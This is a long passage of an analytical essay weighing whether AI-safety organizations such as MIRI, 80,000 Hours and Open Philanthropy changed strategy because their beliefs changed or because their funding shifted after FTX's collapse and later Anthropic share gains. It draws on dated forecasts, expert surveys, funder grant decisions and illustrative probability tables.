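Soares's 2020 admission is the best evidence in this record. He made it before any of the events that might have prompted an excuse, and he named the program that had failed and explained why he was giving up on it. It was also embarrassing for the head of a research institute to tell donors this. But it did him less harm than it might have, because MIRI called its funding situation "good" at the time and wasn't holding a fundraiser that winter.

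Bourgon's update came after the events it describes, so readers have more reason to suspect that he fitted the reasons to the decision. However, he let a colleague disagree in a footnote. The colleague thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and wanted to keep a substantial focus on it. Organizations rarely print an objection to the decision they are announcing, and this one suggests the staff really did argue about it.

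MIRI's later accounts are less consistent. In the April 2024 newsletter, Stewart gave the same two reasons as Bourgon. In a December 2024 post for potential donors, MIRI gave only one reason for its new focus, that alignment research had gone far too slowly. Further down, it mentioned growing public interest as a reason why money might be easier to raise.

MIRI's accounts also differ on dates. The December 2024 post says that MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned to communications and governance in 2023. A year later, another fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025) said that MIRI focused mainly on technical research "from 2000 to ~2022". Bourgon had earlier given a more complicated history, in which the founders first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, took up alignment around 2003, and worked mainly on building communities for several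 years from about 2006.

This is innocent, since fundraising appeals have to be short. But someone who read only the latest version would date MIRI's retreat from research to 2022, the year FTX collapsed and ChatGPT was released, and might blame one of those events for a decision that MIRI's leaders had begun to carry out two years earlier.

### What MIRI could afford

Loss of funding is a poor explanation for MIRI's shift. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists everyone who has given the institute at least $500,000. The list includes Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, the Thiel Foundation, Vitalik Buterin (a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum) and two anonymous Ethereum investors, but not FTX.

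Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and the smaller research program allowed MIRI to go without a formal fundraiser from 2019 until 2025. It spent about $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, and $5.4 million in 2022. At the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, partly because its investments had done well. It probably had more when it chose the new strategy in 2023, since it spent at least $11 million in 2023 and 2024 without a fundraiser.

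Reserves don't remove every financial motive, because a nonprofit that can pay its staff for two years still has to plan for later ones. A donor's wishes could also have mattered. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, about two-thirds of the support that MIRI reported for the year. But in December 2024 MIRI wrote that it didn't know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research would also fund policy and communications. If a large donor had asked for the shift, MIRI's leaders would have had less reason to be unsure. This is only moderate evidence against donor pressure, because an organization seeking donations has some reason to sound unsure of getting them.

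MIRI has kept to the new strategy. In 2025 it promoted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Yudkowsky and Soares that cost the institute far more than it brought in, and drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI said it expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and to end it with $10 million in reserve if it received no more donations. Its middle projection for 2026 was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. Much of that research is on governance, and only a small amount of technical alignment work continues. In 2026 MIRI also started AI StopWatch, an AI news and analysis channel, and collected statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures in favor of international cooperation.

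Donors were slow to respond. MIRI set out to raise $6 million in December 2025 but received about $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money from a grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together, these donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz's gift came about three years after the shift, so it could have motivated the shift only if MIRI's leaders had expected it, but they were still unsure of their old funders a few months before it arrived.

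### Weighing three clues

We can combine the main clues by assigning rough probabilities to them. The figures in the table are invented for illustration. Each explanation starts at 25 percent. The next three columns each show how likely a clue would be if that explanation alone were true. We count greater hope for policy as part of the political opening, not as belief revision.

| Explanation | Pessimism before FTX's collapse and ChatGPT | Ample reserves | MIRI cites the effect of ChatGPT | Product | Final probability |
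|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief revision | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.120 | 31% |
| Money shock | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 2% |
| Political opening | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.240 | 63% |
| Donor preference | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 5% |

Each final probability is that row's product divided by the sum of all four products, 0.384. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) We would expect early pessimism if the leaders had changed their beliefs about research, so it gets 0.8 in the first row. It gets only 0.3 under a money shock, since a nonprofit that loses its funding may have been optimistic beforehand. Ample reserves are unlikely if lost money forced the shift, and somewhat unlikely if MIRI was following a donor, because an organization with two years of savings can risk losing one. They are not evidence for or against the explanations based on beliefs and openings. MIRI would very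 probably cite ChatGPT's effect on public debate if that effect had drawn it into politics, and would have less reason to cite it otherwise.

The low figure for lost money is fairly secure, because it rises to only 7 percent even if we raise the 0.1 to 0.5, so that the reserves no longer count against that explanation.

The political opening's lead over belief revision is much less secure. It depends entirely on the third clue, for which we have to take MIRI's word. Without that clue, belief revision leads by 49 percent to 37. The 0.3 in the first row is also debatable. As Bourgon noted, ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed what both the public and some of MIRI's staff believed about AI, so an organization that shifted because its beliefs changed might have mentioned ChatGPT anyway. If we double the 0.3 to 0.6, the two explanations tie at 48 percent each.

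### Old pessimism and a new opening

MIRI made two changes that probably had different causes, although the table treats the explanations as rivals. Pessimism explains why MIRI scaled back its research from late 2020, when there was no political opening to draw anyone away. It doesn't explain the turn to politics, because MIRI's leaders responded to the failure of their research by looking for other research, and Yudkowsky still saw little hope in persuasion in 2022. The later political opening explains why they turned to politics in 2023. It probably affected MIRI more than it would have affected an institute whose research was going well, which might have hired a few policy staff and otherwise carried on.

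For a combined explanation, we can use the higher figure for each clue, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.32, which is higher than for any single explanation in the table. That isn't enough to prefer the combined explanation, because one that requires two things to be true should usually start with a lower probability. If we give it half the starting weight of each of the others, it ends with 29 percent, compared with 44 percent for the opening alone.

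The order of events favors the combined explanation. Suppose that a retreat from research followed two years later by a turn to politics is three times as likely under the combined explanation as under any single one. The probability of the combined explanation then rises to 56 percent. The factor of three is my guess, and it partly counts the early pessimism twice, so the real increase is probably smaller. Even so, I can't construct a convincing history of MIRI from either cause alone.

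For someone deciding how much to worry about AI, the change of 2020 is more informative than the turn to politics in 2023. It shows that people who had worked on one approach to alignment for three years concluded that it wouldn't succeed in time, whereas the timing of the 2023 turn depended heavily on the public's reaction. MIRI's leaders had also been pessimistic about the outcome before. In 2014, Soares reportedly put the chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at only 5 percent, although he was more hopeful for a time afterward.

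### What 80,000 Hours left unsaid

The announcement by 80,000 Hours in March 2025 is harder to assess. The organization cited shorter timelines, a political window, and, as a practical matter, too few staff to cover AI safety well while also producing new work on other subjects. It denied that its values had changed and described the shift as a response to a changing world.

In the announcement, the staff said that their timelines had shortened over five years, but they didn't say what their earlier forecasts were or when their views moved. A change in 2022 would suggest a quite different history from one in early 2025. They were more open about the strategy's downsides, calling it a bet that might fail and acknowledging that other causes would become more neglected. Yet many of them already regarded AI as the organization's most important priority, and its career advisers already gave preference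 to people interested in AI risk. These staff therefore gave up less under the new strategy than readers who cared about other causes.

*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) gave the effective altruism community the same summary almost word for word. Presenting it to the readers most likely to object took some candor, but the summary isn't independent confirmation of the original because it was copied from it.

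The staff did not discuss their funding. Open Philanthropy has long been the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and Berger and Oehlsen list career advice for people who want to move quickly into AI safety among the work their organization supports, so the shift suited the main funder. The staff may have reached their view independently or anticipated what would get funded, or both organizations may have drawn the same conclusion from the same advances in AI. The staff could have published the same announcement in any of these cases.

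Even if Open Philanthropy favors such advice only for its expected effect, the two organizations' priorities may not be independent judgments about AI. MIRI had recorded its loss of hope in research years before it turned to politics, and it had enough savings to do without any one donor for a while. 80,000 Hours' announcement contains no comparable record. Forecasts its staff wrote before 2025 would be better evidence of when their beliefs changed than anything they said when they announced the new strategy.

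## Dated forecasts and surveys as a direct measure of belief

A forecast published before a strategy shift can't have been invented afterward to justify it. It also isolates one belief, which a budget can't do. If a funder's staff put the risk at 5 percent in 2021 and 10 percent in 2022, their estimate rose, whatever the funder did next. We would still have to find out whether the higher estimate contributed to the shift in strategy.

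The most relevant estimate depends on the kind of shift. A risk estimate matters most for a move from other causes to AI, a timeline for a move from slow work to quick work, and a tractability estimate for the common move from technical research to policy. Unfortunately, people in the field have published many timelines, fewer risk estimates and very few tractability estimates.

### Two forecasters at the main funder

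Two analysts at Open Philanthropy publicly revised their estimates before November 2022. One was Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report forecast when transformative AI would arrive, based on how much computation the human brain performs and the cost of training an AI model of similar size. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the report's results as a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

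Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of its arrival by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. She calculated that what she had learned and thought since 2020 amounted to a likelihood ratio of about three in favor of arrival by 2036. Stein-Perlman's *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022), which announced the revision to other effective altruists on 3 August, confirms its date.

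Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first came from rethinking the question rather than from news. She had come to think that AI could transform the world before it could do nearly everything a remote worker does. Automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because faster progress in AI would soon supply the remaining abilities. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Recent events played a smaller part, although AI had improved faster on some benchmarks than forecasters had predicted.

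The revision had little effect on the budget of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. Cotra, an analyst there, wrote that shorter timelines should in theory move money toward AI from causes such as biological risks. But although her own timeline had changed considerably, she expected no change in allocation, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI than it did and lacked the capacity to find and assess enough grants. She mainly expected to urge people more forcefully to work on AI safety or policy. Her belief might still have mattered later, once FTX's collapse had made money scarcer, in which case the belief and the funding shock would both be causes.

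Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) broke the argument for this risk into six premises, from the feasibility of powerful AI that makes and carries out plans to the permanent loss of human control. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and arrived at about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

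Because Carlsmith set a deadline, his figure combines a risk estimate with a timeline. If someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such AI will exist by 2070, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, her overall estimate is 5 percent. She could double it by deciding that the AI is certain to arrive in time, or that it is twice as dangerous. Carlsmith gives no reasons in his note, so he may have changed his mind about either. He also left aside what anyone could do to lower the risk, so his figures don't reflect how tractable he thought the problem was.

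These revisions, like the pessimism at MIRI that spring, came before ChatGPT and the loss of FTX's money, so neither could have prompted them. But they are the views of two employees who chose to publish their numbers, and their colleagues may have disagreed.

### What machine-learning researchers expected

Surveys of other AI researchers help test whether working for an AI safety organization influenced people there to shorten their timelines. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences, using almost identical questions. Few of them are AI safety specialists. In 2023 only about a tenth said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

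AI Impacts asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The figures below come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022); Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*; and, for the latest round, a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

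| When researchers answered | Invited | Responses | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median probability of extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2022 | about 4,270 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| October 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analyzed) | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved twelve years earlier, while the median risk estimate stayed at 5 percent. In the previous six years, the date had moved only from 2061 to 2059. The later shift is large for such a short time, although some of it may reflect a different mix of people, because AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023.

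The comparison is a placebo test, which checks whether a change also appears where the proposed cause could not have acted. Machine-learning researchers at universities did not usually lose funding when FTX collapsed, yet they shortened their timelines too. We therefore don't need money to explain why timelines shortened at AI safety nonprofits in the same period. The survey is much weaker evidence that informed people had become more afraid of AI by late 2023, when MIRI had already turned to politics.

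The median risk estimate then doubled in the December 2024 round, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026. The mean for the same question rose much less, from 16.2 percent in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), to 18.3 percent a year later. People like round numbers, so a median can stay at 5 percent for years and then jump to 10 when a few more people choose the higher figure. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents in the latest round gave at least 10 percent, compared with 48 percent in 2022 for a similar question about "extremely bad" outcomes.

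Wording alone can make as much difference. In 2022 AI Impacts asked some respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's failure to control AI, and their median answer was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the broader question. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, but different people answered the two questions, only about 150 for each. The response rate has also fallen. The safest reading is that concern rose slightly by the end of 2024.

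The researchers in this last round answered three months before 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AGI, so the announcement couldn't have influenced their answers, which 80,000 Hours couldn't have seen. Both groups had shortened their timelines, which makes the organization's stated reason more credible. But the researchers still gave a date of 2042, while 80,000 Hours wrote of AGI by 2030.

Changes in these surveys' results deserve more trust than the levels, which depend on how the question is asked. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when every occupation, rather than every task, could be automated, the date was 2098. Risk estimates may be even more sensitive to the question's form. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, describes a 2023 experiment in which people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 percent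 when answering in percentages. When they had to answer in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, their median was 750,000 times lower.

Critics also suspect that worried people are more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitations don't mention risk and that about 95 percent of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do. A constant bias wouldn't affect comparisons between rounds, but a falling response rate could change the bias.

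### Surveys about priorities

Some surveys ask how to divide resources, which seems closer to strategy than a question about dates. AI Impacts asked researchers how much society should prioritize AI safety research. The share who wanted it prioritized more or much more rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 69 percent in 2022, even though the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent and the timeline barely changed. Perhaps researchers had come to think that safety research was more useful, or perhaps supporting it had become more respectable.

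A poll of effective altruists about how their movement should divide its money has the same weakness. Someone who says that 40 percent should go to AI has combined her risk estimate, her view of tractability and her values into one number. A change in the average may also reflect a change in membership. If members who cared most about global poverty left after the FTX scandal, the average share for AI would rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

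Survey results can depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median member of an audience at Harvard put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at around 50 percent before the event began, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The slightly different question and the gap of more than two years may explain some of the difference, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on existential risk.

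### Whether money shapes beliefs

Money can change the average belief among an organization's staff through hiring. Suppose ten employees put the risk at 10 percent on average, and a new grant pays for ten more who put it at 30 percent. The average is now 20 percent, though nobody has revised an estimate. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive AI self-improvement than researchers at the leading AI companies were. The companies may hire people who already expect it, or people may come to expect it after they join. Company researchers may also know more about the latest systems.

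A nonprofit's forecast may also reflect deference to funders. According to Astral Codex Ten in early 2022, Open Philanthropy probably had most of the money in the field, and Cotra's report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. A nonprofit might have adopted Cotra's dates because she had studied the question carefully, or because her employer, Open Philanthropy, might pay its salaries. In either case, the nonprofit's forecast would add little evidence beyond hers.

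People can also believe what suits them. Cotra, who was unusually frank about this, suspected that she was revising her timelines too slowly because a large change would make her earlier views look less reasonable. But most of her friends expected AI soon, which she thought helped many of them justify staking their careers on AI risk. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although she assumed that nearly everyone outside her circle would have called them too short. People who own shares in AI companies have a further reason to expect rapid progress.

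The surveys also have ties to funders and AI safety organizations. The FTX Future Fund encouraged the 2022 round and was expected to pay for it until FTX went bankrupt. Harlan Stewart, who was writing MIRI's newsletter by April 2024, is a lead author on the paper about the 2023 round. Grace says she has little incentive to please funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find.

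If money from AI safety donors had produced the shorter timelines, we would expect insiders to change their views and outsiders to keep theirs. At first, this is roughly what happened. Cotra moved her median forecast ten years closer between 2020 and 2022, while machine-learning researchers moved theirs only two years closer between 2016 and 2022. But the researchers then moved theirs another twelve years closer in little more than a year. Cotra was forecasting a different capability, so only the direction of the changes is comparable. Her employer's money may have misled her, but it seems more likely that she was following the subject more closely than the researchers were.

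Advocates funded by safety donors could have influenced the outsiders too, since the pause letter and the statement on extinction both appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But the advocates were warning of danger, and the median estimate of the danger didn't rise. Timeline estimates did change, but researchers could have revised those on their own after using ChatGPT.

People in AI safety also sometimes revise their forecasts in the less alarming direction. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains why he moved toward longer timelines. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field believes only what helps it raise money, though one researcher's example doesn't show what others would have admitted.

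### Better ways to ask

Scoring gives forecasters a reason to be accurate, which may compete with the wish to please a donor. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did slightly worse than people who expected it later, but the difference could easily have been chance. We can't decide whose timeline to believe from one year of scores, and forecasts for 2040 can't be scored soon enough to help.

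Anonymity removes the chance to impress a funder. AI Impacts promised respondents anonymity in 2022. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by researchers at MIT, also used it. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk in three rounds, and after each round they saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. But anonymity doesn't help if an organization has hired people who already agree with its donors, or if its staff sincerely believe what their friends believe.

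Surveying the same people repeatedly removes the effect of hiring, because newcomers can't change the average. It can also reveal changes that separate samples miss. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. Those contacted for the first time gave 2060 as the date for human-level AI, close to the 2058 that other researchers had given in 2016. But among those who had also taken the 2016 survey, the group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

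The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 the median expert predicted that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". In late spring 2026, the institute asked about the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article. Comparing these results with AI Impacts' surveys can't show whether opinion has changed, because the people and questions differ, but later rounds with the same panel could.

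Some of the panel's questions also measure something other than a personal forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would eventually say that AI had followed a "rapid" path by 2030. The corrected version of *Introducing LEAP* reports an average answer of 23 percent. The institute had originally presented this as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ because an expert who is sure that progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid.

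### The missing tractability estimates

Few organizations publish dated estimates of tractability, and this is the main gap in the evidence. Luke Muehlhauser expressed doubts about regulation in 2020, and Open Philanthropy later expressed enthusiasm for it. Both statements are dated, but neither includes numbers.

The MIT study comes closest. Its experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new efforts to reduce them. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that only five stayed above 10 percent when the experts assumed cost-effective countermeasures. The difference is an estimate of how much society could reduce the risks. But the experts counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which is far short of extinction, and they didn't estimate how much more or less a nonprofit would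 achieve by spending an extra million dollars on lobbying instead of research.

Forecasts of public attention could help, because the value of a public campaign depends partly on whether people are ready to listen. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on AI benchmarks for 2025 but overestimated how much the public would care about AI. An organization that made the same mistake might have spent too much money on communication even if its view of the technology was accurate.

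Organizations may have good reasons to keep such estimates private, since they are hard to score and a funder that publishes low ones may offend its grantees. But suppose Open Philanthropy's staff had recorded, in mid-2022 and again in 2024, how much they expected a million dollars to lower the risk if spent on alignment research, and how much if spent on policy. If the policy estimate had risen relative to the research estimate, we would know they had revised the belief most relevant to the shift. Their notes might also show whether they had lost hope in research or had noticed that Congress was paying attention.

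## Gains and losses of money: FTX, Meta shares and Anthropic equity

When nobody recorded a belief, an observer can still look for a moment when circumstances changed but the belief had no reason to. Economists call this a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one possible cause and leaves the others roughly as they were. AI safety suffered two sudden losses of money in 2022 that come close to this. FTX collapsed because its customers' deposits were missing. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell because investors disliked its slowing advertising business and its spending on virtual reality. Neither event required anyone to revise their opinion about AI.

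The later gain, from Anthropic shares, is much harder to interpret, because the AI progress that enriched shareholders also gave people reasons to change their minds.

### What the field lost in 2022

By the end of June 2022, four months after it opened, the FTX Future Fund had committed about $132 million through 262 grants and investments. By September the total had passed $160 million. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that they would probably be unable to honor many of the grants they had promised.

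Grantees lost more than the grants they had been promised but not paid. Some had to return money they had already received, as Transformer noted in its article on Anthropic's wealth, and others worried that FTX's creditors would try to reclaim theirs. Many had also planned around a fund whose staff had talked of spending up to $1 billion in its first year, so they lost funding they had expected but not yet been promised.

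Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value during 2022. Open Philanthropy confirmed that its available capital had fallen, but its leaders said Meta made up less of Moskovitz and Tuna's portfolio than some people assumed, so outsiders can't work out the funder's loss from the share price.

Neither event is a perfect experiment. FTX's fraud embarrassed effective altruists as well as costing them money, so a nonprofit that stopped seeking meetings with senators in December 2022 may have lacked funds or political allies. The collapse also ended the founder's influence over which projects were funded. All of these are circumstances, so the collapse is a better test of whether a shift required a change of belief about AI than of which circumstance mattered most. ChatGPT appeared nineteen days later, so dates alone do little to separate its effects from those of the collapse. The best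 evidence is Open Philanthropy's detailed account of its own decisions.

### How Open Philanthropy raised its bar

The collapse of FTX affected Open Philanthropy, even though it had no money in FTX, because it funded the same field as the Future Fund, whose grantees now needed another funder. Suppose that two funders each have $100 million and that nonprofits ask them for a total of $300 million. Together, the funders can pay for the best two-thirds of the requests. If one goes bankrupt, the other can pay for only the best third, so its funding bar (the lowest estimated value per dollar at which it still makes a grant) rises even though its budget and opinions have not changed.

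The pause of November 2022 covered most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Staff still made some urgent grants, mostly ones that seemed very likely to clear any new bar, and honored existing promises. They also invited the Future Fund's stranded grantees in these areas to apply. They judged these applicants by the usual standard, with some allowance for the value of stability, and warned that a sizable fraction might be turned down.

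Next they ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, plus some made by funders associated with FTX. To compare two grants, they asked which one they would make if they could make only one, relying on rough estimates of impact and on intuition. Sometimes they ranked parts of a grant separately, since a project's first $1 million may do far more good than its second.

Then they estimated how much annual spending would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years, cautiously assuming that these causes would get 30 to 50 percent of everything Open Philanthropy had. Finally, they divided the ranked grants into tiers and decided to fund tier 4 and above, as well as tier 5 under certain conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate.

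About 40 percent of the dollars they had granted over the 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70 percent would have reached tier 5. Their point estimate was that 55 percent of the old grantmaking would have met the new bar. They described this publicly in early 2023, about a month after the pause ended.

The staff denied that the other 45 percent had been bad grants. They attributed the higher bar to less funding from others and more people doing this kind of work, and in November they had also cited their own reduced capital. But they expected their total spending on these causes to stay flat or rise in the coming years, because so many good projects now had no other funder. A grantee could therefore have less money in 2023 even though its funder's total spending had not fallen.

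Open Philanthropy's staff explained that, in theory, a funder should estimate how much good each grant does per dollar and fund everything above a certain value. They had seen several attempts at this, but none had produced numbers they trusted enough to act on, so they set the bar for funding from a budget instead. Even if they had become twice as afraid of AI that winter, the ranking among AI grants need not have changed, although those grants might have moved up relative to biosecurity grants. Greater fear could have raised the budget only by raising the share of money reserved for these causes. Open Philanthropy was still reviewing that share and thought it might end up above 50 percent.

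### Which grants survived, and for what kind of work

The higher bar makes a refusal weaker evidence that a funder has lost faith in a project. Suppose a funder that has lost faith refuses to renew a grant 95 percent of the time, while one that still believes in the project refuses 10 percent of the time. A refusal is then 9.5 times as likely from a funder that has lost faith. After the bar rises, the 10 percent becomes about 45 percent, if the share of past dollars that failed the new bar is a fair guide to the share of grants. A refusal is then only about twice as likely from a funder that has lost faith. A nonprofit that concluded from a refusal in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had turned against its approach was relying on weak evidence, since a funder that still believed in the approach would have refused almost half the time.

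A higher bar for grants doesn't by itself favor policy over research. Suppose a funder used to spend $60 million on research and $40 million on policy. If 55 percent of the spending in each area clears the higher bar, policy's share stays at 40 percent. But if the staff already rated their policy grants more highly, 70 percent of the policy spending might clear it and only 45 percent of the research spending. That would leave $28 million for policy and $27 million for research, raising policy's share to 51 percent. The loss of money would have caused this shift by making the funder act on an opinion its staff already held.

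Open Philanthropy's figures combine its AI, biosecurity and community grants, so outsiders can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth. Readers asked for the ranked list, and several grantees offered to let Open Philanthropy publish their tiers. A breakdown by type of work would be more useful than the individual names. If policy grants were already near the top in the winter of 2022, before most legislators had heard of ChatGPT, some of the later turn toward policy came from earlier judgments about how tractable policy work was.

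If spending stays level and only 55 percent of the old work still qualifies, the funder also has 45 percent of its budget free for new projects or for larger grants to the work that still qualifies. It could spend all of that money on policy or none of it, so explaining its choice still requires knowing what its staff believed about the usefulness of policy work and what its donors wanted.

### How much money changes a researcher's direction

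People don't change their work easily, even for money. The economist Kyle Myers measured this in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), using data from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Scientists there can usually propose whatever they like, but the institutes also offer some grants for work on stated topics. Myers used these targeted offers to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists away from what they already do. He found that moving a scientist even a small distance, to a marginally different topic, takes a substantial amount of expected funding. (Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a one-in-ten chance of $2 million counts as $200,000.)

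Moving from mathematics to lobbying is a much bigger change than moving between neighboring topics in biology. If Myers's result applied directly to AI safety, a funder would have to pay a great deal to turn researchers into advocates, and replacing them would be cheaper. We would then expect money to change what nonprofits do mainly through who joins and who leaves. The share of a nonprofit's work devoted to policy could double without anyone changing the kind of work they do.

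But AI safety groups may change direction for less money. A biologist who dislikes a targeted grant can apply for an ordinary one, whereas a nonprofit in a field with one dominant funder has few other sources of money. Its director may also fear for the jobs of twenty colleagues, which is a stronger pressure than the prospect of a larger laboratory. The grants Myers studied were also tied to specific topics, so his estimate is better evidence about the effect of donors' preferences than about the effect of a general shortage of money like the one that followed FTX's bankruptcy.

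### Global health as a placebo test

Open Philanthropy also gave a great deal to charities that GiveWell recommends, such as those that distribute bed nets against malaria. A higher estimate of AI risk gives a funder no reason to buy more bed nets. If support for these charities still rises and falls with the funder's wealth, then wealth must be affecting its budgets independently of its fear of AI. This is a placebo test, like the comparison with machine-learning researchers, who shortened their timelines even though FTX had not been paying them.

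Open Philanthropy recommended $300 million for these charities in 2021 and tentatively planned $500 million for 2022. In mid-2022 it settled on $350 million, mainly because falling markets had shrunk its capital. This is the clearest response to a change in wealth in the record. The decision came months before ChatGPT's release, when almost nobody suspected that FTX was in trouble.

The next cut is harder to interpret. In late 2023 Open Philanthropy planned an allocation of $300 million for 2023 to 2025, about $100 million a year. By then Meta's shares had regained most of what they lost in 2022, so if wealth alone had set the allocation, it should have recovered somewhat. A higher estimate of AI risk could explain the cut without any loss of wealth, as in the earlier model of a funder with three causes. But Open Philanthropy's staff may have found better uses for the money within global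 health. A fall in the placebo is therefore weak evidence about either the funder's wealth or its fear of AI.

An increase in global health spending is more informative, because greater fear of AI should reduce that spending. In July 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. In its announcement, it cited expectations of "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". The same month, Berger said that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, in part because it wanted to spend faster in response to these trends. So the staff were expanding their plans for malaria and poverty because they expected money that had mostly not arrived.

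Their beliefs about AI may still have changed. If the model's funder doubles her risk estimate while her budget grows from 100 to 160, her AI spending doubles from 60 to 120 and her global health spending stays at 40. If her budget grows by more than that, her global health spending rises too. The increase for GiveWell shows that greater fear of AI can't have been the only thing changing Coefficient Giving's budget, but it doesn't show how much of the growth in AI spending came from fear and how much from wealth.

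Another flaw in the placebo is that shorter AGI timelines can raise this year's spending on causes unrelated to AI, at the expense of later years. Someone who expects AGI within ten years may see little point in saving money to fight malaria in 2045, when the world may be unrecognizable, and may want to buy bed nets now. Berger's wish to spend faster is as consistent with this motive as with new wealth. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether Coefficient Giving had raised the total it expected to give over the coming decades or only expected to give the same total sooner.

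### Why Anthropic's shares make a worse experiment

In late 2022, the field's funding shrank while AI was becoming more impressive. Organizations would be expected to spend less if they were responding to the lost money and more if they were responding to greater alarm about AI, so an observer had some chance of telling which had changed their strategy. This was harder in 2026, when increased funding and greater alarm both pushed spending upward.

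Investors valued Anthropic at around $20 billion as recently as 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, and at $965 billion in a private financing in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). The company's models improved greatly in between, and this was a common cause of changes in timelines, politics and the share price. If a nonprofit whose donors own the shares doubled its policy staff over those two years, its growth would correlate closely with the share price even if the donors had given it no extra money.

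The connection is unusually direct at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public. He concluded that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If the plan starts to look more likely to work, investors should pay more for the shares and safety researchers should expect dangerous AI sooner.

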